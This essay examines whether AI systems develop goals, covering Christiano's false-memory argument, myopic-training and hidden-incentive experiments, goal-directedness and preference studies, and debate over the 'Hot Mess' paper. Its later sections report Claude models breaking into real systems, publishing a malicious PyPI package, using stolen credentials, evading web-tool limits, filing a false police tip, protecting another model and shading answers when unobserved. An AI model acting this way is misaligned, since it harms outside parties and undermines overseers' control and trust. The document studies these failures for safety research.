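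In *Optimization and goals*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes two problems with trying to build much more capable systems without goals. The first is that a goal may be the easiest way to get the job done, so programmers add one deliberately. For example, nobody can list every mess that a tidying robot might meet, so it may be simpler to score how tidy the room is and have the robot search for actions that raise the score. The second is that programmers may try to leave goals out and fail. Ordinary software doesn't acquire goals by accident, but Christiano thinks a system trained by gradient descent can, because people specify only what counts as good performance and training determines how the system achieves it.

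The essay probably dates from late 2014. Christiano listed it in *Recent AI safety work* among his ideas for building useful agents without goals. The copy on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, is a repost. Its index, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, was last edited in February 2016 and gives his Medium blog as the original source. He was therefore writing before modern language models, about a robot controlled by a kind of network that he said would have to work far better than any did at the time.

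### A design with no room for plans

Christiano was looking for faults in his own proposal. In *Approval directed agents* he had suggested building systems that take whichever action a human overseer would approve of most, without weighing long-term consequences. He expected such a system to be about as useful as a goal-directed one in most situations, and more robust to errors. A reader of *Recent AI safety work* asked how the system would differ from a copy of the overseer's mind. Christiano replied that it would only have to predict what the overseer would approve of, just as a goal-directed agent predicts which actions turn out well without simulating the universe.

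The version he examines has two parts, which could both be neural networks. A chooses actions and S updates the memory:

s₀ = 0

a_t = A(s_t)

s_{t+1} = S(s_t, x_t)

The memory s is a list of numbers that starts out as all zeros. At each step t, A looks at the memory and outputs an action a_t. Then S combines the old memory with the latest sensor reading x_t to make the new memory. To gather training data, the engineers let the current version control a robot, record what its sensors pick up, and write down how much they would approve of each action it could take at each step. If r_t(a) is their approval of action a at step t, training adjusts A and S to make the total approval as large as possible:

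r₁(a₁) + r₂(a₂) + r₃(a₃) + …

This total covers the whole future, but if A chooses differently at step 5, only r₅ changes, because the next memory depends on the old memory and the recorded sensor reading, not on the action. The best possible A therefore picks the most-approved action at every step and ignores everything afterwards. Christiano describes it as essentially a classifier that labels each memory with an action, much as a face classifier labels images.

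S is different because what it stores at step 5 feeds into the memory at every later step and so can affect all later approvals. Suppose the memory has room for only one of two facts. One would raise approval by 1 on the next step and then be useless. The other would raise it by 1 on each of ten steps later in the day. Training on total approval favours keeping the second fact, and the engineers would want that, since a robot that kept only what it needed for its next action would forget nearly everything. Christiano calls this "the shadow of plans".

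He expects a well-trained S to go further. A has little time to compute, so if the robot sees a puzzle, S has to work out the answer over many steps and store it in case someone asks. S might also save space by not storing a fact that the robot will soon hear again. To do that reliably, S has to predict what the robot will observe, how S itself will then update the memory, and what A will do as a result. Each of these abilities makes the robot better at its job, but together they amount to predicting the consequences of different memories and choosing the memory that leads to the best consequences.

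### A false memory that pays

During training, the recorded observations are fixed, so whatever S stores, the next sensor reading is the one an earlier version of the robot received. Once the robot is working in the world, its memory affects its actions, which affect what it observes next. In Christiano's mildest example, a robot forgets where an item is, fails to find it when asked, and gets a reminder. A good general-purpose learner would learn that forgetting a fact tends to bring a reminder, and could start to rely on this.

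S could also use false memories. Suppose a user has just told a workshop robot where all the tools are, but its memory can't hold the whole list for long. (The numbers are invented.) With a faithful memory, the robot fetches the right tool most of the time and earns 0.8 approval on each of the next 22 steps, for a total of 17.6. Now suppose S stores a false memory of the user asking for a written list. The robot spends two steps writing the list and earns nothing for them, because nobody asked for it. But it can then read the list, so it earns 1.0 on each of the other 20 steps, for a total of 20.

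| | Total approval on fixed recordings | Total approval in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful memory | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| False memory | 16 | 20 |

On fixed recordings, the false memory loses two steps of approval and gains none, because no list ever appears in the recorded sensor readings. The total is 20 × 0.8 = 16. Training would therefore discourage false memories. In the world, the list does appear, and the false memory increases total approval if more than eight steps remain after the writing.

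A still chooses each action greedily, as the design intended, and does not plan. When the memory indicates that the user asked for a list, writing one is the action the user would approve of most. But over all 22 steps, the robot gives up approval now to get more later. In Christiano's most extreme case, which he admits is facetious, S stores a false memory of the user asking the robot to build another AI whose goal is to maximise the robot's future approval. Someone who wanted the highest total approval would not object to this, but that person would want a goal-directed system.

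The least certain part of the argument is its inference from how S was trained to how S would behave in the world. Training never rewards the false memory, so S would have to reach it by a general method, such as predicting total approval for each possible memory and storing the one with the highest prediction. S might instead have learned habits, such as remembering the location of anything that people have asked for. These habits could score nearly as well on the recordings and would never produce a false request. Christiano accepts that simple rules could do the same job, but he expects them to converge to rational behaviour as the training data grows. He may be right in the limit, but he doesn't say how much data it would take.

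He concludes that a weak S would show neither goals nor human-level reasoning, while a powerful enough S might have goals and would certainly be superhuman. Goal-directed behaviour probably appears somewhere in between, but he doesn't know whether it would come before or after human-level ability. He dislikes relying on a system that behaves as intended only while it is good enough to be useful but not "too good".

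### Four possible responses

Christiano considers four ways to respond, and isn't satisfied with any of them. One is to stop trying to build intelligent systems without goals, and to design safety measures on the assumption that every capable system has them. He thinks it is probably too early to give up. Another is to postpone the problem until such systems exist. He finds this tempting, but would prefer to understand the danger in advance. He also thinks theorists can still make progress before they need experiments, and would be more willing to wait if their work had stalled.

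A third option is to apply the approval rule to the memory as well, so that S stores whatever the overseer would most approve of storing. The engineers would then have to work out how the system should organise its knowledge, which neural networks normally learn for themselves. Christiano thinks this could be a serious problem, though perhaps a manageable one.

The remaining option is to stop rewarding S in training for approval in the distant future. The engineers could instead train S to produce a memory that is useful on the next step, and hope that the same way of updating works over longer periods. He calls this "a pretty optimistic assumption", because a memory is useful mostly for its long-term value.

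About ten years later, Wu, Morris and Levine tested something close to this last option in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024). Most language models are transformers, networks that process text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The results computed at earlier tokens stay available at later ones. In ordinary training, an error at a later token also adjusts the computation at earlier tokens, which can teach the network to prepare information in advance. In what they call myopic training, Wu and colleagues blocked those adjustments, so training adjusted the computation at each token only to improve the prediction made there.

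A model's internal state often carries information about words it has not yet reached, which has two possible explanations. In *pre-caching*, the network computes things that are useless now because they will help later. With *breadcrumbs*, whatever helps with the present word happens to help with later ones too. A network with myopic training can leave breadcrumbs but can't learn to pre-cache, so the difference in performance between myopic and ordinary training shows how much pre-caching matters.

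One experiment gave a small two-layer network a task that was hard to do without preparation. The network read a series of random numbers. At each position it usually had to repeat the current number, but with probability p it had to give the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers x. Calculating ten sines at once is difficult for such a network, and it is much easier to calculate and store each sine when its number arrives.

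| Error when the sum is needed with probability p | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

A network that always answers zero has an error of 1.26, so the myopic networks had learned very little about the sums. When p is 0.01, the chance that a stored sine never gets used is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, yet the ordinary network still learned to store it.

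Ordinary language needed much less preparation. With small models such as GPT-2, myopic training did little harm, so breadcrumbs explained most of the apparent foresight. Pre-caching became more important as models grew, and it was no longer negligible in Pythia 2.8B, which has 2.8 billion weights. Christiano's optimistic assumption therefore held fairly well for small language models, less well for larger ones, and not at all for a task that depended on stored work. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found that foresight depends on the task. Models trained only to predict the next token carried a good deal of information about distant tokens when a problem was best solved by working backwards from the end, but mainly about the next few tokens when they produced text that followed a formal grammar.

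Storing work for later predictions is not steering, because a model in this kind of training can't change the text it is about to read, just as S can't change the recorded sensor readings. But when the model writes text for a user, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so what it stores can affect what it later reads. Wu and colleagues' experiments compare errors on fixed data, so they can't show whether a model would ever take advantage of this.

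### Short-sighted learners that invest in the future

A false memory could also be selected for even if the robot has no foresight. Suppose a company trains ten versions of the workshop robot, runs each for a month, and keeps the one with the highest total approval. If one version has a quirk that makes it write lists nobody asked for, the company will probably keep that version. It has then selected for the quirk's long-term benefits, although no part of the robot predicted them.

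Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this kind of selection experimentally. They studied algorithms that change their own future inputs. A news recommender, for instance, can become more accurate by learning to predict users' clicks better, or by driving away the users who are hard to predict. They call an incentive *hidden* if it exists but the learner would not learn to act on it, however much ability and training it had. If an algorithm gets no feedback about the later effects of its choices, the incentive to drive users away should stay hidden.

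They built very simple tests to check whether it stays hidden. In one, a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always adds ½ to the present round's reward but takes 1 from the next round's. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 a round, and one that always defects averages −½. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to value only the present reward, so a learner passes the test if it defects. With ordinary training, almost all of them defected.

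The researchers then added population-based training, a common technique. It trains many learners side by side, and at regular intervals replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Although the rewards were unchanged, large populations often learned to cooperate. A learner that happened to cooperate was in a better position by the time the algorithm compared scores, so the algorithm copied it. None of the learners could have looked ahead, because each one's policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting.

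Cooperation appeared even when the algorithm compared the learners after every round, which left no time for cooperating to improve a learner's later scores before the next comparison. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the algorithm was responding to a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, and so has a higher present score. They supported this explanation with a different method, Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each choice. Because Q-learning mostly repeats the choice with the highest estimate, it usually gets −½ when it defects and 0 when it cooperates. In three runs out of five, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, although it counted only the present reward and there was no population to select from.

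A second test gave similar results. The learner had to guess two random numbers that each averaged zero, so its best guess was zero for both. But guessing more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict on the next step. Ordinary learners did not exploit this, while large populations often gave up accuracy on one step to gain it on the next.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping. They moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that whatever it invested benefited the next learner to arrive. This reduced the unwanted behaviour in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in some small populations.

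The remedy failed in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, where showing people an article increased their interest in its topic, and users stayed or left depending on how much they liked what they saw. These changes happened under any algorithm, but population-based training made the recommender more accurate and made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Less accurate ones caused less drift than recommenders trained the ordinary way. This fits Christiano's worry about systems that behave well only until they become good at their task.

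The experiments support his broader point better than his specific mechanism. They show that removing the future from a learner's objective doesn't guarantee that its behaviour will ignore the future, because selecting among learners can bring the future back in. They don't show a system reasoning its way to a false memory, and learners with only one or two adjustable numbers could hardly have done so.

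Short-sightedness can also cause harm. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) analyses how an AI system's planning horizon affects its incentive to change what people want. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and weakens the incentive for influence whose benefits come slowly. In one example, turning a user into a conspiracy theorist becomes worthwhile only from the third step. But a system with a short horizon can also miss the long-term downsides of influence. Clickbait gets more engagement today but makes users trust the recommendations less afterwards. A recommender that plans one step ahead always chooses it, while one that plans further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

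The clickbait recommender does not aim to make people distrustful, and it does not need to predict what they will be like next month. Earlier theoretical work showed that a perfect short-sighted agent may contain very little information about the world, but the recommender doesn't need much to do damage. A program can therefore have no goal for the future and still push the future in one direction. To avoid that effect, people have to examine how the program's outputs affect its users as well as what is inside the program.

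### Coding agents told to choose for themselves

Another way to look for goals is to give a capable system no task. The software engineer Changkun Ou (2026) describes informal trials of this kind in a blog essay, *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*. He gave a coding agent a clean computer and told it only to decide for itself what to do. The agent chose a goal, carried it out and restarted, then chose another goal based on what the previous round had left behind. Each run lasted 42 rounds.

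Claude, from Anthropic, built a simulator for Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow and die on a grid. Codex, from OpenAI, built a to-do list. Ou restarted several times with a fresh machine, and each agent chose the same project every time, although Claude varied the programming language. After 42 rounds, both projects were unmaintainable. Claude had put tens of thousands of lines into a single file, and Codex had introduced a complicated architecture too early.

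In another run, Ou suggested that Claude spend about 80% of its effort improving existing work and 20% exploring. Claude then went deeper into the mathematics of cellular automata, whereas without this advice it had kept adding shallow features. So the advice changed what Claude worked toward, even though it didn't mention what to build.

Ou acknowledges several limits of these trials. Both models had learned from enormous amounts of code, and giving them a computer with a terminal strongly encouraged them to write more. The set-up did not allow an agent to compose music or do nothing. He used the same model versions throughout, did not systematically control how random the outputs were, and did not try a different kind of environment. He thinks the choices probably reflect what the models absorbed in training. A to-do list is a standard exercise in programming courses, so it is unsurprising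 that a model would produce one when it has little else to go on.

Claude was told to find a goal and carry it out, so it already had a goal, and much of its persistence came from the loop that restarted it 42 times. The repeated choice also doesn't show that Claude was steering toward the Game of Life. Every run began from the same blank machine, and a billiard ball also follows much the same path each time it is hit in the same way. Ou could have learned more by deleting the simulator halfway through a run, or leaving a half-finished project of another kind on the machine, and watching whether Claude went back to the Game of Life.

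## Do today's AI agents behave like optimisers?

Ou gave his coding agents no task, so his trials couldn't show how hard an agent works at a goal someone has set. Most agents do get a task, so researchers can measure how much of its ability an agent uses and check whether its failures look like steady pursuit of a different goal. Experiments on models from 2024 and 2025 suggest they are fairly weak optimisers, though some of the incidents Anthropic reported in 2026 suggest much stronger optimisation.

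### How much of its ability does a model use?

A model may do badly because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by testing a model's abilities in short exercises and then giving it a larger task that needs all of them. The score is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

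where the random result is the average from choosing actions at random. A score of 0 means that the model did no better than chance, and 1 means that it used everything it had. A weak model can therefore score 1 on a task it does badly. Maximum entropy goal-directedness makes no such allowance for ability.

The tasks take place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. In the simplest task, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but a single reading of a 9 cm block is typically off by about 0.9 cm, while the average of nine readings is off by about 0.3 cm. With four blocks, a tower made from a random pair averages 15 cm, and one made from the tallest pair averages 17 cm. Suppose a model's measurements are accurate enough for it to build towers averaging 16.8 cm, but its towers average only 16.2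 cm. Its score is (16.2 − 15) ÷ (16.8 − 15), or 0.67.

| Task | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Most models measured too little |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Several models used their full ability |
| Plan and execute | Build those two towers, although one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant text interrupts | The best models scored very high |
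| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | No model clearly used its full ability |

Everitt and colleagues ran eight models in March and April 2025: three versions of Google's Gemini (1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model attempted every task 30 times for each number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and also in a test where a 15-block tower kept falling and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests the score reflects something fairly general about a model.

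Measuring was the main weakness. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each. One reading was 11.32 cm, although no block was taller than 10 cm. The model wrote that it should probably measure again, added "for now, I'll proceed", and built a poor pair of towers.

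Long conversations often make language models less accurate, so Everitt and colleagues checked whether length caused the shortfall. They led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length explains only part of the shortfall. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved a little when told to "really go for it" and got worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

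A low score doesn't show that a model has no goals. Companies train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, and a model that stops after one reading may be doing what that training rewarded. Everitt and colleagues accept this and say they measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt. They also had to leave out models that reason at length before acting, because these often made up the simulator's replies.

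### Do a model's stated preferences fit a utility function?

A different approach is to ask a model what it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because answers vary, they asked repeatedly and in both orders, then fitted a formula for how often a model picks x over y:

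P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If two outcomes have equal averages, the model picks each half the time. If x's average is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks x 84% of the time.

Shah showed that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but this fit could have failed, because the formula has to predict choices across the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes using only two numbers per outcome. It predicted small models' choices rather badly and larger models' choices better. Circular preferences like the mug trader's made up less than 1% of the triples sampled from the largest models, whereas coin tosses would produce them a quarter of the time.

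Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. They then asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. This is evidence that the utilities have some influence on open-ended answers, but a model that names a different option in more than a third of cases is not a very good utility maximiser.

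Some of the preferences were disturbing. The researchers calculated from GPT-4o's choices between different numbers of people that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny any such preference if asked directly. Larger models also rated futures in which their own preferences had changed as less desirable, though Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show that models resist such changes.

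The method has weaknesses as evidence that these models are optimisers. A model must answer "A" or "B", so it can't report the kind of gap in its preferences that Thornley described, where an agent neither prefers one option nor is indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues take decisive answers as a sign that preferences are complete, but a model forced to choose may still have such a gap. Asking each question in both orders removes the effect of position on average, but it also makes a model that always picks the first option look indifferent.

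In a later study, *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same multiple-choice question about being disconnected, and it switched between two answers almost every time. They chose this example because it was among the most variable they had. Mazeika and colleagues' formula would treat it as a near tie, which summarises many answers fairly but poorly predicts what the model will do in a single conversation.

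### Are a model's failures systematic?

The theory behind *The Hot Mess of AI* is that more intelligent systems may be less consistent, and may fail like a person who is "a hot mess" instead of like a machine set on the wrong target. To test it, Hägele and colleagues divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts at the same task. *Error-incoherence* is the share that variance contributes, added up over all the questions i:

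error-incoherence = Σ_i variance_i ÷ Σ_i error_i

At 0, the model makes the same mistake every time. At 1, its mistakes cancel out on average.

The coding experiments are the easiest to follow, because each automated check of the code either passes or fails. If a check fails in a fraction q of attempts, the error is q, the bias² is q² and the variance is q(1 − q). The error-incoherence for that check is therefore 1 − q.

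| Failures in 30 attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

A failure that happens rarely thus counts as highly incoherent, and one that always happens counts as perfectly coherent, whatever its cause.

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. The models answered graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repaired faults in real software (SWE-bench), and answered questions about topics such as being shut down. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they gave each model ten sets of worked examples and took three answers with each set. For multiple-choice questions, they used a measure of error based on probabilities,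 and two other ways of calculating error gave similar results.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or the number of actions it took, in every setting. To test whether this was only because models reason longer about harder questions, Hägele and colleagues also divided the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, meaning that its wrong answers were less alike.

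Telling a model to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the model had more chance to catch its own mistakes. Combining several answers reduced error-incoherence much more. With o4-mini, averaging E answers divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged. If bias² and variance start out equal, averaging ten answers cuts error-incoherence from 50% to about 9%. But an agent usually can't undo actions such as deleting a file or sending an email, so it can't average over several attempts at them.

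The effect of model size varied. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 family showed a similar pattern, but the errors of Meta's Llama 3 models did not become less consistent with size on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

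Hägele and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 15 people by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote their study. Four of them listed 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions. Without knowing the hypothesis, five others ranked these by intelligence and the remaining six ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent. But the people ranking coherence had to judge several things at once, including whether one fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and whether the entity undermines itself. A company with many projects might do badly on the first and quite well on the second, so the ranking is weak evidence about either.

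### Training a network to imitate an optimiser

In the study's most direct experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to copy an optimiser. They wrote a program that walks downhill in fixed-length steps toward the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. The bowl was up to 50 times more steeply curved in some directions than in others, which makes the descent harder. They recorded 20,000 of the program's walks, each 4,096 steps long, and trained the transformers, which had about 47,000 to 5 million weights, to predict the next step digit by digit.

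Each transformer then generated its own path of 2,048 steps, predicting each step from the position the last one had reached. The researchers ran this from 4,096 different starting points and compared the end points with the true lowest point. Error-incoherence rose with the number of steps. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so the average end point got close to the target before individual paths became reliable.

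Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it over a long sequence, which seems reasonable for this experiment. In Flint's terms, the walker that the networks copied has a wide basin of attraction, while the copies had learned the direction of the target but didn't recover well from their own small errors. However, the networks always chose their most likely prediction, so repeating a walk from the same start would have given the same result. The variance here is therefore between starting points, whereas in the language model experiments it is between attempts at the same question. The experiment also can't show that a network would develop its own objective (a learned optimiser), because the networks were trained only to copy an existing optimiser.

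### What the critics dispute

The study attracted strong criticism, much of it about the word "incoherence". In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critic writing as RobertM argues that the study uses the word sometimes for a technical ratio and sometimes in its everyday sense. Under the ratio, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost wholly incoherent, though it hardly ever makes a mistake, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

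Sohl-Dickstein agreed about the broken model. He replied that the nearly perfect model would still be safer than one with the same amount of error from bias, because any wrong goal it pursued would vary between copies and over time. But he made an exception for models that companies had trained toward a bad goal. Another member of the team conceded that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name, and that the study doesn't measure whether a model's errors are consistent *within* a single attempt. Hägele and colleagues revised the blog post that accompanied the paper and now refer mostly to incoherence in errors.

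Agents can become less coherent even as companies compete to build ones that work for longer without losing track, though some readers thought this absurd. Suppose a model fails at 40% of long tasks, and half of that error is variance. Its successor fails at 5%, and 90% of that error is variance. The successor's errors are less coherent, but it is a far more reliable optimiser. A commenter on RobertM's post proposed distinguishing how well a system's parts work together, compared with how well they could, from how much they can accomplish together. Google is probably less coherent than when it had ten employees by the first standard, but far more coherent by the second.

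RobertM's objection to the imitation experiment is also fairly strong. The small networks were biased because they lacked ability, not because they were inclined to walk toward the wrong place. The check that fails in 30 attempts out of 30 may likewise fail because the model can't write that part of the code. High bias is therefore consistent with pursuing a wrong goal but is poor evidence of it. Sohl-Dickstein said he didn't understand the distinction, since lack of ability could itself cause a behavioural tendency. He has a point about predicting behaviour, but the distinction is essential for deciding whether a network has a goal.

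The two sides also disagree about models that deceive their makers. RobertM thinks the study rules them out by assumption. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a deceptive model would consistently produce an outcome that nobody wanted, which is bias by definition. His answer holds if the test includes the situation in which the model acts on its real aim. A model that behaved well whenever researchers were watching would make only its ordinary mistakes in the test, which might well look random.

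RobertM's complaint that the conclusions go too far is strongest for those about future systems. *The Hot Mess of AI* suggests that failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Its reason is that optimisers are a tiny proportion of all the systems that change over time. Systems that produce grammatical English are also a tiny proportion, yet training finds them. Sohl-Dickstein accepted this and said he meant that any useful property takes hard work to train. He still expects trends measured in small models to predict the failures of much more capable ones better than thought experiments do. Extrapolating from small models has often worked for total error, but it is less clear that it works for the share due to variance, which already moves in different directions in different experiments.

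Another critic questioned the comparison between longer and shorter attempts. On many questions, a short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one can be made to support any of them. The experiments can't rule out that longer attempts produced more varied answers for this reason, rather than because long reasoning destabilised the model.

A third critic accepted the main finding but thought it lumps together three different failures. A model may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, fail to look up something it needed to know, or take in everything relevant and still choose badly. The critic expects the first to be the most common in long tasks. Repeating the instruction just before the decision should fix only the first failure, and giving the model a way to ask for information should fix the second. Testing these changes would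 be useful because only the third failure would suggest that a model was aiming at the wrong thing.

### Agents that kept going

All these results describe old models. Hägele and colleagues tested Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini in the summer of 2025, and companies have since replaced all three. They have also replaced GPT-4o and the other commercial models that Everitt and colleagues tested. The newest evidence about long tasks comes mostly from cases where something went wrong.

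Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade a limit on its web tool. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one of the forms was a made-up tip to the police. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the effects minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

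More serious incidents had come to light during security tests. In September, Anthropic analysed four in which Claude models broke into real computer systems while attempting exercises that involved finding a hidden piece of data. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left it open. There were seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

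In the worst of them, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. It needed an email address to register and a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for payment credentials and cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

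Mythos 5's behaviour contrasts sharply with that of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which didn't measure its blocks a second time. The two models were doing different tasks, so the comparison doesn't establish a trend. But Mythos 5 behaved much as Flint's definition of an optimising system requires, because it kept pursuing the same goal by other means when it met obstacles. The case also shows a gap in Everitt and colleagues' score, which counts only success at the task and so doesn't penalise a model for breaking into a stranger's computer to succeed.

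This conduct seems to come from persistence at whatever task the model has, rather than from a stable goal of its own. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise, and no attempt to hide the evidence. It describes the fault as recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. The October cases fit that description. Fetching a web page and sending a form to the police each got the model further with some job, but they had no result in common that a hidden goal would explain.

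Anthropic also reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence, which is more informative than reading the record alone. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, so its aim depended partly on what it thought the assignment permitted. Mythos 5 responded less to the changes. Stronger hints that the systems were real made it mention possible harm more often but didn't meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task, which is evidence against a fixed determination to complete it.

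Persistence at an assigned task therefore seems the better explanation, though not for everything researchers have seen. Anthropic has collected cases in which a model acted on a motivation of its own against the user's instructions, for example by protecting another model, influencing an evaluation or steering a human colleague. The company selected these cases to make abstract dangers concrete, so they show that such conduct can happen but not how often. A model that protects another model in one scenario may not do so in the next, and unless it does so repeatedly, it is hard to call its motivation a stable goal.

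A further set of tests shows that a model can be persistent within a run but inconsistent between runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers trials by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 had internet access by design. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. If we score each run as a pass or a fail, the formula for coding checks gives an error-incoherence of 1 − 9/43, or 79%. By that measure the misconduct was mostly random error, although the model could still pursue its task persistently within the nine runs.

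Oddly, the same arithmetic gives newer models a higher error-incoherence because they misbehaved less. In a simulated copy of one of the September incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The successors' error-incoherence would be about 70%, up from 20% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about the improvement because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

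A model's statements about such actions are a poor guide to whether it will take them. In a business test that Anthropic recalls in its September analysis, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. A list of its stated preferences would probably have ranked price-fixing low. When researchers asked Mythos 5 about the PyPI incident, its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its replies. These cases pose a serious problem for the method of Mazeika and colleagues, who infer a model's goals from its answers to questions.

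Severe incidents are rare in Anthropic's records. After finding the fourth, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as bad. This result is reassuring about how often agents have done serious harm, but less so about what they are disposed to do, because in most runs agents have no open internet connection and no reason to break into anything.

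## Do trained networks contain goals and plans?

Claude Mythos 5 kept trying to publish its malicious package after each setback, but we can't tell from its behaviour whether anything inside the network represented that target. Researchers can look for such a representation more directly in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while it works. Theorists disagree about what researchers should expect to find there.

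### Three views of what training produces

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and four colleagues suggested that gradient descent, itself an optimiser, might produce a network that is also an optimiser. A network that faces a huge variety of situations can't store the right response to each. A general procedure for searching among possible actions takes up less room and also works in new situations, so training may well produce one. The search needs some standard for rating the actions. Training evaluates only the network's outputs, so any standard that gives good results on the training examples can survive, even if it isn't the one the programmers intended.

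Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced a mismatch of this kind in 2022. They trained a network on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, then moved the coin. The network often ran past it to the end. It may have been searching for the end of the level, but a simple tendency to run right would explain the result equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that the network was a learned optimiser.

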